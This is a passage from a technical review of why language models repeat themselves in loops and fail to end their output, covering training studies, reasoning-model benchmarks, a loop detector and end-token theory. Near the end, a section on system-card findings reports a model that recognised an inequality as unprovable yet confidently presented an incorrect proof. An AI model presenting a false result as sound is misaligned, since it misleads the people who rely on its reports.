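Neither the standard objective nor repetitive data therefore produces loops in every case. Li and colleagues compared training objectives on the same Wikipedia data, including ScaleGrad, which changes the training signal to favour words that have not yet occurred in the passage. Rep-2 fell from 47.05% with the ordinary loss to 12.49% with ScaleGrad. Since ScaleGrad also trains only on human text, a model can repeat much less without being trained on its own output. This is evidence against exposure bias as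 a necessary cause, but it doesn't rule out the objective as a whole.

Li and colleagues argue that ScaleGrad works because it penalises repetitions in the data. When they applied ScaleGrad only to repeated words, which made up 19% of the total, rep-2 was 17.53%, compared with 22.97% when they applied it to a random 19% of words. Repeated words therefore matter more than others, but the random version still achieved about 70% of the full reduction, which is hard to explain by the repetitions alone.

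The tendency to repeat also depends on the stage of training. Guan and Huang trained a GPT-2 on 1,000 Wikipedia sequences and found that it learned to repeat first. Early in training, it predicted an already used token at about 90% of positions, whether or not the human writer had repeated a word there. The share fell with more training but was still much too high when the model's loss on unseen text began to rise, which is when developers often stop. Longer training brought the share close to the human level, but by then the model had memorised its data and wrote incoherent text. Guan and Huang did not determine whether this order of learning comes from the objective, the architecture or generating text token by token.

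Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) point out in *MAP's not dead yet* that even an error-free model could give a degenerate text the highest probability if its training data were slightly contaminated. Suppose one page in 10,000 is the same broken page, which repeats one menu line over and over, and every other page is unique. The broken page then has a probability of 0.0001, higher than that of any single real article, so a perfect model would rank it first. Yoshida and colleagues found that various degenerate texts remained the most probable outputs of models as large as LLaMA-7B. Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable whole text, so this effect can explain only some loops.

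### Two families of models trained on the same text

Experiments that vary the training data usually involve a few small models built to one recipe. Vera Zúñiga instead compared 17 existing models in the September 2026 census mentioned above, where each new token is the most probable one after the last two:

xₜ₊₁ = the token x with the highest p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Vera Zúñiga uses the term "fixed point" for a token that a model reaches and then repeats forever. The fixed-point fraction is the share of 96 random starting pairs that end in a fixed point. For the Pythia model with 410 million parameters, it was 0.458 (44 of 96).

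The most informative comparison is between Pythia and GPT-Neo, two families of transformer models that the same laboratory trained on the Pile, a large public text collection. The fraction was between 0.365 and 0.802 in four Pythia models, and between 0 and 0.052 in three GPT-Neo models. Size does not explain the gap, because the fraction was 0.432 in Pythia with 160 million parameters and 0.052 in GPT-Neo with 125 million. The fraction also stayed high in Pythia over a 14-fold range of sizes and low in GPT-Neo over a 22-fold range.

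The line break was the most common end point for paths in all four Pythia models and the two larger GPT-Neo models. In Pythia, a line break led to another line break, so the path stayed there, whereas in GPT-Neo a line break led to something else. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where the paths go and something in the network determines whether they stay. It is not known what in the network does this, because the two model families also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and other settings.

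Pythia also includes versions trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. If duplicates caused fixed points, these versions should have fewer. In the 410-million-parameter model, the fixed-point fraction was 0.458 before deduplication and 0.427 after, almost no change. But this null result is weak evidence against the data account, for two reasons. The deduplicated text was shorter, so training went through it about one and a half times and used many documents twice anyway. Deduplication also removes copies of whole documents, not the recurring words within a passage that Li and colleagues studied.

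Deduplication did change the network in other ways. *Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) gives the model each token twice, with no other input, and records which token it predicts next. The original Pythia predicted the same token again for only 8 of 3,471 tokens, so the deduplicated version's disagreement with it on 2 tokens about whether the token continues itself is not negligible. For tokens that did not continue themselves, the two versions predicted the same next token 64% of the time. The same weights at two levels of numerical precision agreed 71% of the time, so deduplication changed the predictions somewhat more than rounding did.

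Vera Zúñiga also used the census to test Fu and colleagues' theory that inflow, rather than frequency, leads to repetition. In 12 of 13 models with usable data, the most common end point was among the top 10% of tokens by inflow, but common words tend to have high inflow. Compared with the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the end point had unusually high inflow in only one model, which contradicts the theory.

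The census is observational, so it cannot refute an experiment that changed the training data and measured the effect. It also uses a two-token window and no prompt, and a prompt can change the result greatly. In *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a nine-token prompt from a table of contents raised the fraction from 0.214 to 0.979 in one model and lowered it from 0.510 to zero in another. Vera Zúñiga also did not check whether models with many fixed points loop more often in ordinary output, so the contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo may have no visible effect on the text they generate.

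### How data shape the copying circuits

The data and the network partly overlap as causes, because training data determine which circuits a network develops. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained 60 small models on artificial text, controlling how often a token recurred in a passage and how reliably the same token followed it again. When 10% of positions held a recurring token, induction heads formed if the earlier continuation followed it again at least 30% of the time, but not if it did so 10% or 20% of the time. Repetition within passages therefore helps create these heads, which copy earlier text.

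Repeating whole documents can have the opposite effect. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained models on mostly unique text plus a small set of documents that recurred many times. They held the share of repeated tokens fixed, often at 10%, and varied how many times each document appeared. A few repeats, or very many repeats of a tiny set, did little harm, while intermediate numbers of repeats did the most. Showing a model with 800 million parameters 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced its performance almost to that of a model with 340 million.

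A rough calculation by Hernandez and colleagues shows why training might accept such damage. The larger model has a loss of about 2.0 per token, and a model half its size has about 2.2. If the larger model memorises the repeated tenth of its data perfectly but becomes as poor as the smaller one on the rest, its average loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so memorising helps during training even though it makes the model worse on new text. The model cannot memorise the documents if they are repeated too few times, and it can memorise a tiny set with little downside.

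Training on repeated data harmed copying more than general performance. Hernandez and colleagues tested copying by giving the models the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* 11 times in a row. When 3% of the training data was repeated, at the most harmful number of repeats, the models copied only as well as models a third of their size, while their loss on ordinary text matched that of models about 13% smaller. A standard measure of induction heads also fell disproportionately. In the worst-affected small models, further copies of the paragraph did not make the next copy any easier to predict, so the usual self-reinforcement was absent.

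*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) confirmed with newer training methods that the harm from duplicated documents peaks at an intermediate number of repeats. The most harmful number fell from about 1,400 in a model with 34 million parameters to about 155 in one with 344 million. A simple linear regression on duplicated data showed the same kind of peak, so the peak does not depend on attention heads. Neither this study nor the earlier one measured loops, so they give developers no reason to expect that removing duplicates alone will prevent looping. If loops depend on induction heads, duplicated documents might even make them rarer.

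### An experiment that would separate the accounts

The training data best explains why Guan and Huang's model looped in 96% of outputs after one training set and under 2% after another, but not why models repeat so much more than the text they learned from. The training objective may explain part of this gap, since ScaleGrad reduced it without any change to the data. Differences between networks would explain why models trained on the same corpus behave differently, but so far the evidence for them comes from two-token inputs.

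A decisive experiment would vary all three factors together. Researchers could train small models on ordinary text and on a version matched for subject and length but with fewer repeated words in each passage. For each text, they could use the ordinary loss and one that also trains the model to continue its own output, without directly penalizing repetition. They would run all four combinations of text and loss with the Pythia and GPT-Neo recipes, using several random seeds, and measure the loop rate and the strength of the induction heads.

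If the training data are the main cause, the less repetitive text should reduce loops under both objectives and both recipes. If exposure bias matters, practice on the model's own output should reduce loops even with ordinary text. If the recipe matters, Pythia and GPT-Neo should differ in all four combinations of data and objective. The factors would probably interact, since changing either the data or the objective alone removed most of the repetition from small GPT-2 models.

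## Why do reasoning models loop on hard problems?

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and many of them loop far more than the chat models they come from. Pipis and colleagues found that Phi-4, a Microsoft chat model, rarely looped on competition mathematics, while its reasoning version looped in 43% of outputs under greedy decoding. Many steps in these chains lead back to earlier ones, such as restating the problem or rechecking a result. These steps are easy to write for any problem, so a model that has not learned how to continue a solution can end up repeating them.

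### Loop rates on contest problems

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. Each answer could run to 30,000 tokens, and they applied no repetition penalty. Every model looped at temperature 0 (greedy decoding), and looping became rarer as the temperature rose.

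Developers trained several of the models by distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a teacher model. Under greedy decoding, the students OpenThinker3-1.5B and OpenThinker3-7B looped in 30% and 10% of their answers, while their teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that learned its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop only as often as the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues attribute the extra loops to errors in learning. The teacher is also the largest of the three models, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of size, but a small model's limited capacity also causes learning errors.

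Models also tend to loop more on harder problems. For each model, Pipis and colleagues used accuracy at a temperature of 0.8 to pick the five hardest and five easiest of the 15 problems in each contest paper. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. Only the two Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated sentences such as "We'll produce answer in plain text", which could happen only on problems they could solve.

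### When the right step is hard to learn

Pipis and colleagues give a short proof of how imperfect learning can turn a good teacher into a looping student. Suppose there are n equally common kinds of situation, each with its own right step. In situation i, the teacher takes the right step aᵢ with probability 1 − p. With probability p it takes an easy step a₀, such as restating a known fact. The student cannot tell the situations apart, so it has to use the same probabilities q₀, q₁ … qₙ in all of them. Its average training loss is

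loss = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

Since the probabilities must sum to one, the loss is lowest when each equals the frequency of that step in the training data:

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

If the teacher takes an easy step with probability p = 0.3 and the right step with probability 0.7, greedy decoding from the teacher always makes progress. A student that can't tell the right step from four others (n = 5) divides the 0.7 equally among the five and gives each 0.14, but the easy step keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding from the student therefore always picks the easy step, and if that step leads back to the same situation, the student loops forever. The easy step is the most likely choice whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here, so confusing three steps is enough.

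To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a transformer with 85 million parameters to find paths in small graphs. Each graph has a start node connected to a root, and five arms of four nodes lead away from the root. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start node and a goal at the end of one arm, and must write a walk to the goal. Along an arm, the model can look up the only way forward in the list. At the root, it must choose between five arms, a choice that models trained to predict the next token fail to learn. In the training walks, each move went towards the goal with probability 0.7 and back to the start with probability 0.3.

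The trained network behaved much as the proof predicts. With greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the root, and it reached the goal in only 5.48% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking an arm at random. When the arms were only two nodes long, the network learned which arm to take at the root and stopped looping. Smaller networks looped even on these short graphs. A two-layer network returned from the root to the start 10.35 times per walk, and a one-layer network did so 52.96 times. This may be why small reasoning models loop more than large ones.

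The same numbers explain what temperature does and fails to do. At temperature T, the student's probability of going back from the root is

0.3^(1/T) / (0.3^(1/T) + 5 × 0.14^(1/T))

The probability of going back is 0.90 at a temperature of 0.2, so the student would go back about nine times on average before entering an arm. The trained network averaged 6.16 returns at that temperature. At a temperature of 1, the probability falls to 0.30 and long loops become rare, but the student still hasn't learned which arm is right. In a variant where the training walks sometimes entered wrong arms, the network at temperature 1 took 67.4 steps on average, compared with 24.6 for a perfect student. Similarly, OpenThinker3 rarely looped at high temperatures but still wrote longer answers than its teacher.

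To get evidence from a real model, Pipis and colleagues returned to the problem about sorting letters into two-letter words. They cut off OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer where its final loop began and had both student and teacher continue from there. With greedy decoding, all five of the student's continuations looped and none of the teacher's did. They then sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7 and asked GPT-5 whether each contained at least one of the key insights. GPT-5 found such an insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's. The gap fits the theory, although part of it must come from choosing a point at which the student had already failed.

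### When the same mistake comes back

A model can also loop while moving forward, if it makes the same mistake after every restart. Pipis and colleagues studied this with a version of the graph task in which no choice is hard to learn. The training walks pick an arm at random, follow it to its end and return to the start if the goal is not there. A perfectly trained network would give each arm a probability of 0.20. The actual network's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but its most probable arm was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the start. Independent errors would produce a match only about 20% of the time.

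Greedy decoding turns such a small lead into a loop. Under greedy decoding, the network visited its most-used arm 11.84 times per walk on average and reached the goal in 44.43% of cases. At every positive temperature tested, the average fell to about 2.1 visits and the network reached the goal in about 99% of cases. At temperature 1, the walks were also as short as the teacher's. Raising the temperature therefore works well when the errors in learning are small, but not when the model has never learned the right step.

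The errors must come partly from the network's learned probabilities, not just from copying its previous choice, because its second most probable arm also stayed the same on 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never picks the second choice. When Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each arm already visited became 0.1 less likely, the network no longer repeated an arm under greedy decoding and always reached the goal.

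The two kinds of error can also combine. Suppose there are ten arms, and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.5 and each of four wrong ones 0.125. A student that cannot tell the arms apart tries one and fails. It can now recognise that arm as wrong, so it gives it the teacher's probability of 0.125. The other nine share the remaining 0.875, or about 0.097 each. The failed arm is therefore the most probable choice, and greedy decoding picks it again. A network trained on such walks reached the goal in 15% of cases with greedy decoding and 79.8% at temperature 1.

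OpenThinker3-1.5B repeatedly made this kind of mistake on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. An error in its reasoning implied that the last digit was 0, which the problem rules out. The model noticed the contradiction, restarted, and made the same error several more times. When its teacher continued from the first contradiction, it corrected the error in all five greedy attempts. OpenThinker3-1.5B eventually got past the error too, but then kept rechecking sums such as 7 + 6 + 4 = 17. When the teacher continued from that later point, it also looped under greedy decoding. Text full of repeated mistakes may therefore cause a model to loop when it would not have done so by itself.

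In these graphs, the self-reinforcement found in ordinary language models appeared only after Pipis and colleagues added looping walks to the training data. One looping walk in every thousand was enough to make the probability of returning to the start rise towards 1 as a loop continued. An earlier version of the paper gives different figures because they later retrained the graph models to fix a padding error, but the main conclusions did not change.

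### LoopBench

Duan and colleagues looked for tasks that provoke loops. Their benchmark, LoopBench, has 700 items, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require arithmetic to hundreds of decimal places: square roots, long division and Newton's method for finding roots. The other four are the Tower of Hanoi, puzzles about liars and truth-tellers, path planning, and puzzles in which people deduce hidden numbers from what others know. GPT-5 wrote the items. The model being tested is instructed not to skip any steps.

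Duan and colleagues count two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a group of digits repeats for more than 500 tokens in total. In a statement loop, one or more sentences recur more than a set number of times. The table gives the rates at a temperature of 0.6 for open models and at default settings for commercial ones.

| Model | Type | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% |
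| Qwen3-8B | reasoning | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | reasoning | 27.8% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-base | no post-training | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | chat | 19.0% | 0.8% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, thinking mode | commercial service | 18.6% | 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | commercial service | 5.0% | 0.3% |

Numerical loops are about as common in models without reasoning training as in those with it, while statement loops occur mainly in reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues' account explains this difference well, because only reasoning models have learned to write many reflective sentences. A higher temperature reduces statement loops much more than numerical ones. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, statement loops fell from 61.4% at a temperature of 0.1 to 3.9% at 1.0, while numerical loops fell only from 30.6% to 14.9%. In Phi-4-reasoning, numerical loops rose instead, from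 19.7% to 38.9%.

One of the benchmark's published examples has no solution, and in another the correct answer can itself count as a loop, which affects what these rates mean. The first requires a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9) that avoids every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. Each move changes the sum by exactly one, so every path has to pass through a point with a sum of 3. The second requires 700 decimal places of the square root of 99,980,001. That root is exactly 9,999, so all 700 decimal places are zeros, which would count as a numerical loop in a model that writes one digit per token. Duan and colleagues don't report how many items have such faults.

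### From an impasse to a verbatim loop

Statement loops often begin when a model can neither solve a problem nor stop working on it. Duan and colleagues describe Qwen3-32B working on a puzzle about twelve people, each of whom either lies or tells the truth. The model correctly found that two different answers satisfy every statement. Because such puzzles usually have only one answer, it wrote "I must have made a mistake", looked for the mistake, and found both answers valid again. It repeated this until the wording no longer changed.

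Before a model starts repeating itself word for word, it writes many words that open a new line of thought, such as "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively". Duan and colleagues compared 50 outputs that looped with 50 that did not, and found that both the number of these words and the share of attention they received were highest just before the repetition began. The comparison doesn't show that the words cause the loop, since a model that is stuck on a problem would probably write more of them anyway. Antidoom, a training method discussed later, also uses a list of words that tend to start loops.

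In the semantic phase that comes before verbatim repetition, the recurring sentences mostly express doubt, as in "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." When verbatim repetition begins, the model's entropy collapses. Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is:

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x), summed over the vocabulary

Next-token entropy is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when a single token has a probability of 1. In the loops that Duan and colleagues plotted, entropy dropped sharply to near zero at the onset, and activations for the same word in successive cycles became almost identical. Pipis and colleagues describe two outputs of OpenThinker3-1.5B in which confidence rose more gradually. The semantic phase might account for some of this difference, because how abrupt the change looks depends on where one places the start of the loop.

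Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to how the model distributes its attention. Most of it goes to the first few tokens and the most recent ones, so a plot of attention against position is V-shaped. In a loop, the recent tokens are all copies, and the extra attention they receive favours further copying. This explanation is compatible with the role of induction heads, but the evidence for it is weaker, because Duan and colleagues observed the attention pattern without altering it to see whether the loop would stop.

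Numerical loops have a simpler cause. A long decimal expansion can contain correct repetition, such as a run of zeros or a recurring group of digits, so the recent text can be full of repeats before the model makes any mistake. The model then has to stop after the right number of digits, even though almost everything it has just written makes another repetition more likely.

### An early warning

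The semantic phase offers a chance to detect a statement loop before the model repeats itself word for word. Duan and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on the model's activations to separate looping from normal text, and it was right more than 98% of the time in every model they tested. While the model writes, they average its last-layer activations over each sentence i and compute a score xᵢ, which is positive when the sentence resembles looping text. They then add up the scores with a method called cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

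Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

The reference value r is the average score in normal outputs. Each sentence changes the sum S by its score minus r, but S never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when S stays above a threshold h for several sentences in a row. Suppose S starts at zero, r is 0.2, h is 2 and the alarm requires three sentences. If every sentence then scores 0.9, S grows by 0.7 per sentence, passes h at the third sentence and triggers the alarm at the fifth. A single sentence with that score would raise S only to 0.7.

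In tests on eight models, the detector caught between 64% and 76% of statement loops about 37 to 51 sentences (roughly 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before verbatim repetition began. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. The test sets contained similar numbers of looping and normal outputs, but loops are much rarer in practice, so a larger share of alarms would be false. For Qwen3-8B, the detector caught 64% of loops and had a false-alarm rate of 30%. At those rates, only about one alarm in five would be correct on LoopBench, where about 10% of this model's outputs contain statement loops. About one in thirty would be correct on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which the model looped in 1.5% of outputs.

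An alarm is therefore better suited to triggering a mild response than to cutting off the answer. Duan and colleagues inserted the sentence "Conclude now and provide the answer" into looping outputs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finished its reasoning in 88% of these outputs when they inserted it at the early warning, compared with 80% when they waited for three verbatim repetitions. For Qwen3-8B, the earlier insertion raised the share only from 70% to 72%. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

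### Do larger models loop less?

Duan and colleagues report no significant link between a model's size and its tendency to loop, while Pipis and colleagues found that larger models in the same family loop less. The results for the models most relevant to this question are closer than these conclusions suggest:

| Model | Contest problems, any loop (Pipis and colleagues, temperature 0) | LoopBench, statement loops (Duan and colleagues, temperature 0.1) | LoopBench, numerical loops (same test) |
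|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 61.4% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | – | 45.1% | 30.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 45.4% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | – | 10.3% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 7.1% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 7.6% | 33.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 7.9% | 38.1% |

The two studies agree on the DeepSeek models. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, the loop rate on the contest problems and the rate of statement loops on LoopBench both fell by about a quarter. Pipis and colleagues found their largest drop between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but Duan and colleagues did not test any model as small as 1.5 billion.

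The disagreement comes mostly from numerical loops. In the Qwen3 family, these became more common with size while statement loops became somewhat rarer, so the total hardly changed (29%, 27% and 31% for the three sizes at a temperature of 0.6). Contest problems seldom require hundreds of digits, so few of the loops that Pipis and colleagues counted are likely to be numerical. Nobody has explained why numerical loops became more common with size. Larger models might be more likely to attempt the whole calculation instead of giving up early, but Duan and colleagues did not check this. Being larger also doesn't help a model when there is no path to find.

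Comparing models from several families, as Duan and colleagues did, can also easily miss a modest effect of size, because training makes a larger difference. QwQ-32B looped in 4% of its answers to the contest problems and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in 37%, although the two models are the same size. LoopBench shows a similar gap in statement loops.

Decoding settings affect how often models loop. Duan and colleagues measured these rates with a repetition penalty of 1.1 on the open models and temperatures of at least 0.1. At a temperature of 0.1, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model looped five times (17%) on the 30 AIME problems from 2025, and the 32-billion-parameter model looped three times. With so few problems, a difference of two loops is almost no evidence about the effect of size. Together, the two studies support the view that larger models get stuck repeating words less often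 when their training is similar, but they give no reason to expect the same for long strings of digits.

### Answer thrashing

Models sometimes loop even after they have worked out the right answer. Anthropic named this behaviour "answer thrashing" in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In one example from training, the model calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. It noticed the error each time and tried to correct it, with remarks such as "I keep writing 48 by accident," but still gave 48 as its final answer.

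Anthropic traced this case to a wrong answer label in the training data, which had given the model a higher reward for 48 during reinforcement learning. Among the internal features that led to the wrong number, Anthropic found one that promotes the output "48" and was already active while the model was reading the problem. The model had apparently memorised the wrong answer, which then competed with its calculation.

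In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), Anthropic reports that thrashing also affects text that has no answer label, such as variable names in code, and now suggests that memorised sequences in general can cause it. *Answer Thrashing*, a page of notes on the system card, describes two of the examples. In one, the model kept writing "81.0 mW" when its reasoning called for 405 or 810. In the other, it tried to write the name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but repeatedly wrote "UseFieldNameByDefault".

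Thrashing resembles the repeated mistake in the problem about divisibility by 22, since the same error returns at the same point. But OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating a faulty argument in that problem, whereas in thrashing the model reasons correctly and makes the error when it writes down the result. More reasoning may not help much, because every attempt at a correction leads back to the point where the model reverts to the memorised sequence.

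Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurs in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than in those of Opus 4.6, and does not expect users to notice it in everyday use. The model usually recovers and gives the correct output, but occasionally it gives up and returns something like an empty list. Anthropic also averaged the model's activations over 40 episodes. Patterns that Anthropic associates with words such as "stubborn" and "outraged" became stronger at the first wrong output and returned to their usual level when the model recovered. These changes make the episodes recognisable from the model's activations, but they don't show that the patterns keep the loop going.

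Mythos Preview also loops on problems it cannot solve. When Anthropic gave it an unprovable algebraic inequality, it soon identified the problem as underspecified. It wrote several times that it was stuck, but continued. It then settled on a trivial case where the free variables are zero, went through that approach 56 times, and confidently presented an incorrect proof.

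## Why does a model sometimes fail to end its output?

A model ends its output by predicting the end token, and it can fail to do so even when its text doesn't repeat. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) reports on two reasoning models diagnosing clinical cases without worked examples. In 942 of 1,600 runs, the model used up its token budget without finishing. Only 14 of these runs left any visible text, because the rest used the whole budget on hidden reasoning. All 14 texts were coherent analyses that broke off mid-sentence, and none triggered a repetition detector. The other 928 runs may have looped in their hidden reasoning, but nobody could check this afterwards. Long answers don't explain the failures of at least one of the models. Its visible answers had a median length of about 100 characters, yet in 173 of 400 runs it used 8,192 tokens without giving an answer.

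### When an output is certain to end

Let pₜ be the probability of the end token at step t if the output has not ended earlier. The probability that the output is still running after T steps is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_T)

The output is certain to end only if this product approaches zero as T grows. As Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, this happens exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite, provided that no single pₜ equals 1. The end token can therefore become less and less probable without putting the ending at risk, as long as the decline is slow enough:

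| End-token probability at step t | Sum over all steps | Chance of passing 100 tokens | Chance of never ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 at every step | infinite | 0.00003 | 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | infinite | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.1 at first, then half as much at each step | 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

In the first case, the chance of passing 100 tokens is 0.9 to the power of 100. In the last, the chances of continuing at each step are 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, and their product approaches about 0.81. About 81% of outputs therefore never end, although the end token is possible at every step. The middle case comes from a small recurrent network that Du and colleagues constructed. Its outputs are certain to end, but their average length is infinite because long outputs do not become rare quickly enough as length increases.

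The halving cannot continue forever in a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. Du and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers is certain to end its output eventually if the software samples from its unaltered probabilities. Its activations stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes, so the end token's probability can't fall below some positive minimum. But the proof doesn't establish how large that minimum is. If the end token had a probability of one in a million at every step, the output would eventually end, but it would still reach a cap of 16,384 tokens 98% of the time.

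A verbatim loop can make the end token unlikely, because each repetition makes the repeated words more probable and leaves less probability for all other tokens.

### Decoding rules that exclude the end token

The guarantee for transformers assumes that the software can pick any token, but most decoding rules allow only some. Greedy decoding allows only the most probable token, and top-k sampling draws from the k most probable. Nucleus (top-p) sampling draws from the smallest set of top tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold.

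Suppose that at every step the two most likely tokens are ordinary ones with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, and the end token is third with 0.1. Sampling from all tokens almost always ends the output within 100 tokens, as in the first row of the table. Greedy decoding never ends it, and neither does top-k sampling with k = 2 or nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.4. With k = 3, the end token's probability rises to 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17, so the output tends to end sooner than when sampling from all tokens.

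Welleck and colleagues proved that the rule for choosing tokens can make a recurrent network's output endless, even if the network would otherwise end with certainty. Their example network always gives the end token a positive probability but ranks it last, so any rule that excludes even the least probable token produces endless output. Because the proof shows only that such networks exist, Welleck and colleagues also trained ordinary recurrent networks on Wikipedia paragraphs and counted outputs of at least 1,500 tokens, more than ten times the longest training text. With greedy decoding, a simple network reached this length in 12.35% of cases and an LSTM, a more advanced type, in 1.53%. Neither network reached it with unrestricted sampling.

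Sampling from the two most probable tokens, instead of always taking the top one, can greatly reduce runaway generation. In *A Non-Monotonic Self-Terminating Language Model*, Choi, Cho and Lee (2022) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. With greedy decoding, 27% of its outputs ran past 1,000 tokens, but with top-k sampling and k = 2, practically none did. The end token may often have ranked second, or the random choice may have prevented loops. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2, 25% of outputs still ran past 1,000 tokens, because a single token often has a probability above 0.2 and then becomes the only candidate.

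Welleck and colleagues' simplest remedy is to include the end token among the candidates at every step. This restores the guarantee that the output will end, but the text can still repeat in a loop until the end token is chosen. Some inputs can also keep a model from ending its output, as *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) reports for models that process both images and text.

### Building the end into the model

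Adding the end token to the candidates does not help greedy decoding, which needs the end token to become the most probable one. Welleck and colleagues therefore changed how the network computes the end token's probability. In their self-terminating model, the network produces a number sₜ between 0 and 1 − ε at each step, where ε is a small constant, and

pₜ = 1 − s₁ × s₂ × … × sₜ

Each new factor makes the product smaller, so pₜ can only rise, and it is always at least 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ. Welleck and colleagues used ε = 0.0025 for GPT-2, so pₜ must exceed one half by step 277 at the latest, and greedy decoding then has to choose the end token. The share of outputs that reached 500 tokens fell from 37.91% to zero. However, the model became worse at predicting Wikipedia text, with perplexity rising from 20.92 to 27.25.

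Choi and colleagues suspected that this drawback arose because the end token's probability could not fall. Suppose the training data contain "I am a boy" and "I am a boy, and you are a girl." equally often. After "boy", the end token should have a probability of one half. If the text continues with a comma, that probability should drop to almost zero until the end of the longer sentence. In a self-terminating model, it would have to stay at one half or above. If each word and punctuation mark is one token, the model would have six chances to stop between the comma and the final period, so its probability of completing the sentence would be at most 1 in 64.

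Their alternative keeps the rising minimum but lets the probability move freely above it:

pₜ = aₜ + (1 − aₜ) × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ)

Here aₜ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the network's current state, so it can be high after a full stop and low in the middle of a clause. The minimum still approaches 1, so every output must eventually end. The table shows results for GPT-2 with greedy decoding, averaged over ten training runs. The last column follows from the formula.

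| Model | Perplexity | Outputs over 1,000 tokens | When pₜ must exceed one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.72 | 27% | no guarantee |
| Non-monotonic, ε = 0.00001 | 20.69 | 23% | after about 69,300 tokens |
| Non-monotonic, ε = 0.0005 | 21.63 | 7% | after about 1,390 tokens |

The smaller ε avoids the increase in perplexity, but it also removes most of the benefit. GPT-2 can process only 1,024 tokens, so it never comes close to the point at which the guarantee takes effect, and the difference between 27% and 23% is well within the variation between training runs. The larger ε reduces long outputs but raises perplexity modestly.

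The original self-terminating design did even worse with the small ε. With nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.2, 73% of its outputs passed 1,000 tokens, compared with 25% for the ordinary model. In this design, the end token's probability can't fall once it has risen, so training probably has to keep it low at every point where the text could stop. A mathematical guarantee of ending is therefore useful only if it takes effect at about the length of a normal answer, and normal lengths vary too much for a single ε to suit them all.

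### Length as a substitute for completeness

Ideally, a model would end its output when the task is complete, but it can also learn to use length as a cue because end tokens tend to appear at certain lengths in training. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of this in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*. They trained small LSTMs on strings of nested brackets, giving some networks an end token after each string and others none. In the simplest version, all training strings were 88 to 116 symbols long, so the networks trained with end tokens never saw one after a shorter string.

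The researchers then tested how reliably each network favoured the correct closing bracket in strings about ten times longer. Networks trained with the end token scored between 0.60 and 0.68, and those trained without it scored between 0.86 and 0.98. In the networks trained with the end token, activations shifted steadily with position in the string. Beyond the trained lengths, they moved into a range the networks had never used, and the predictions got worse.

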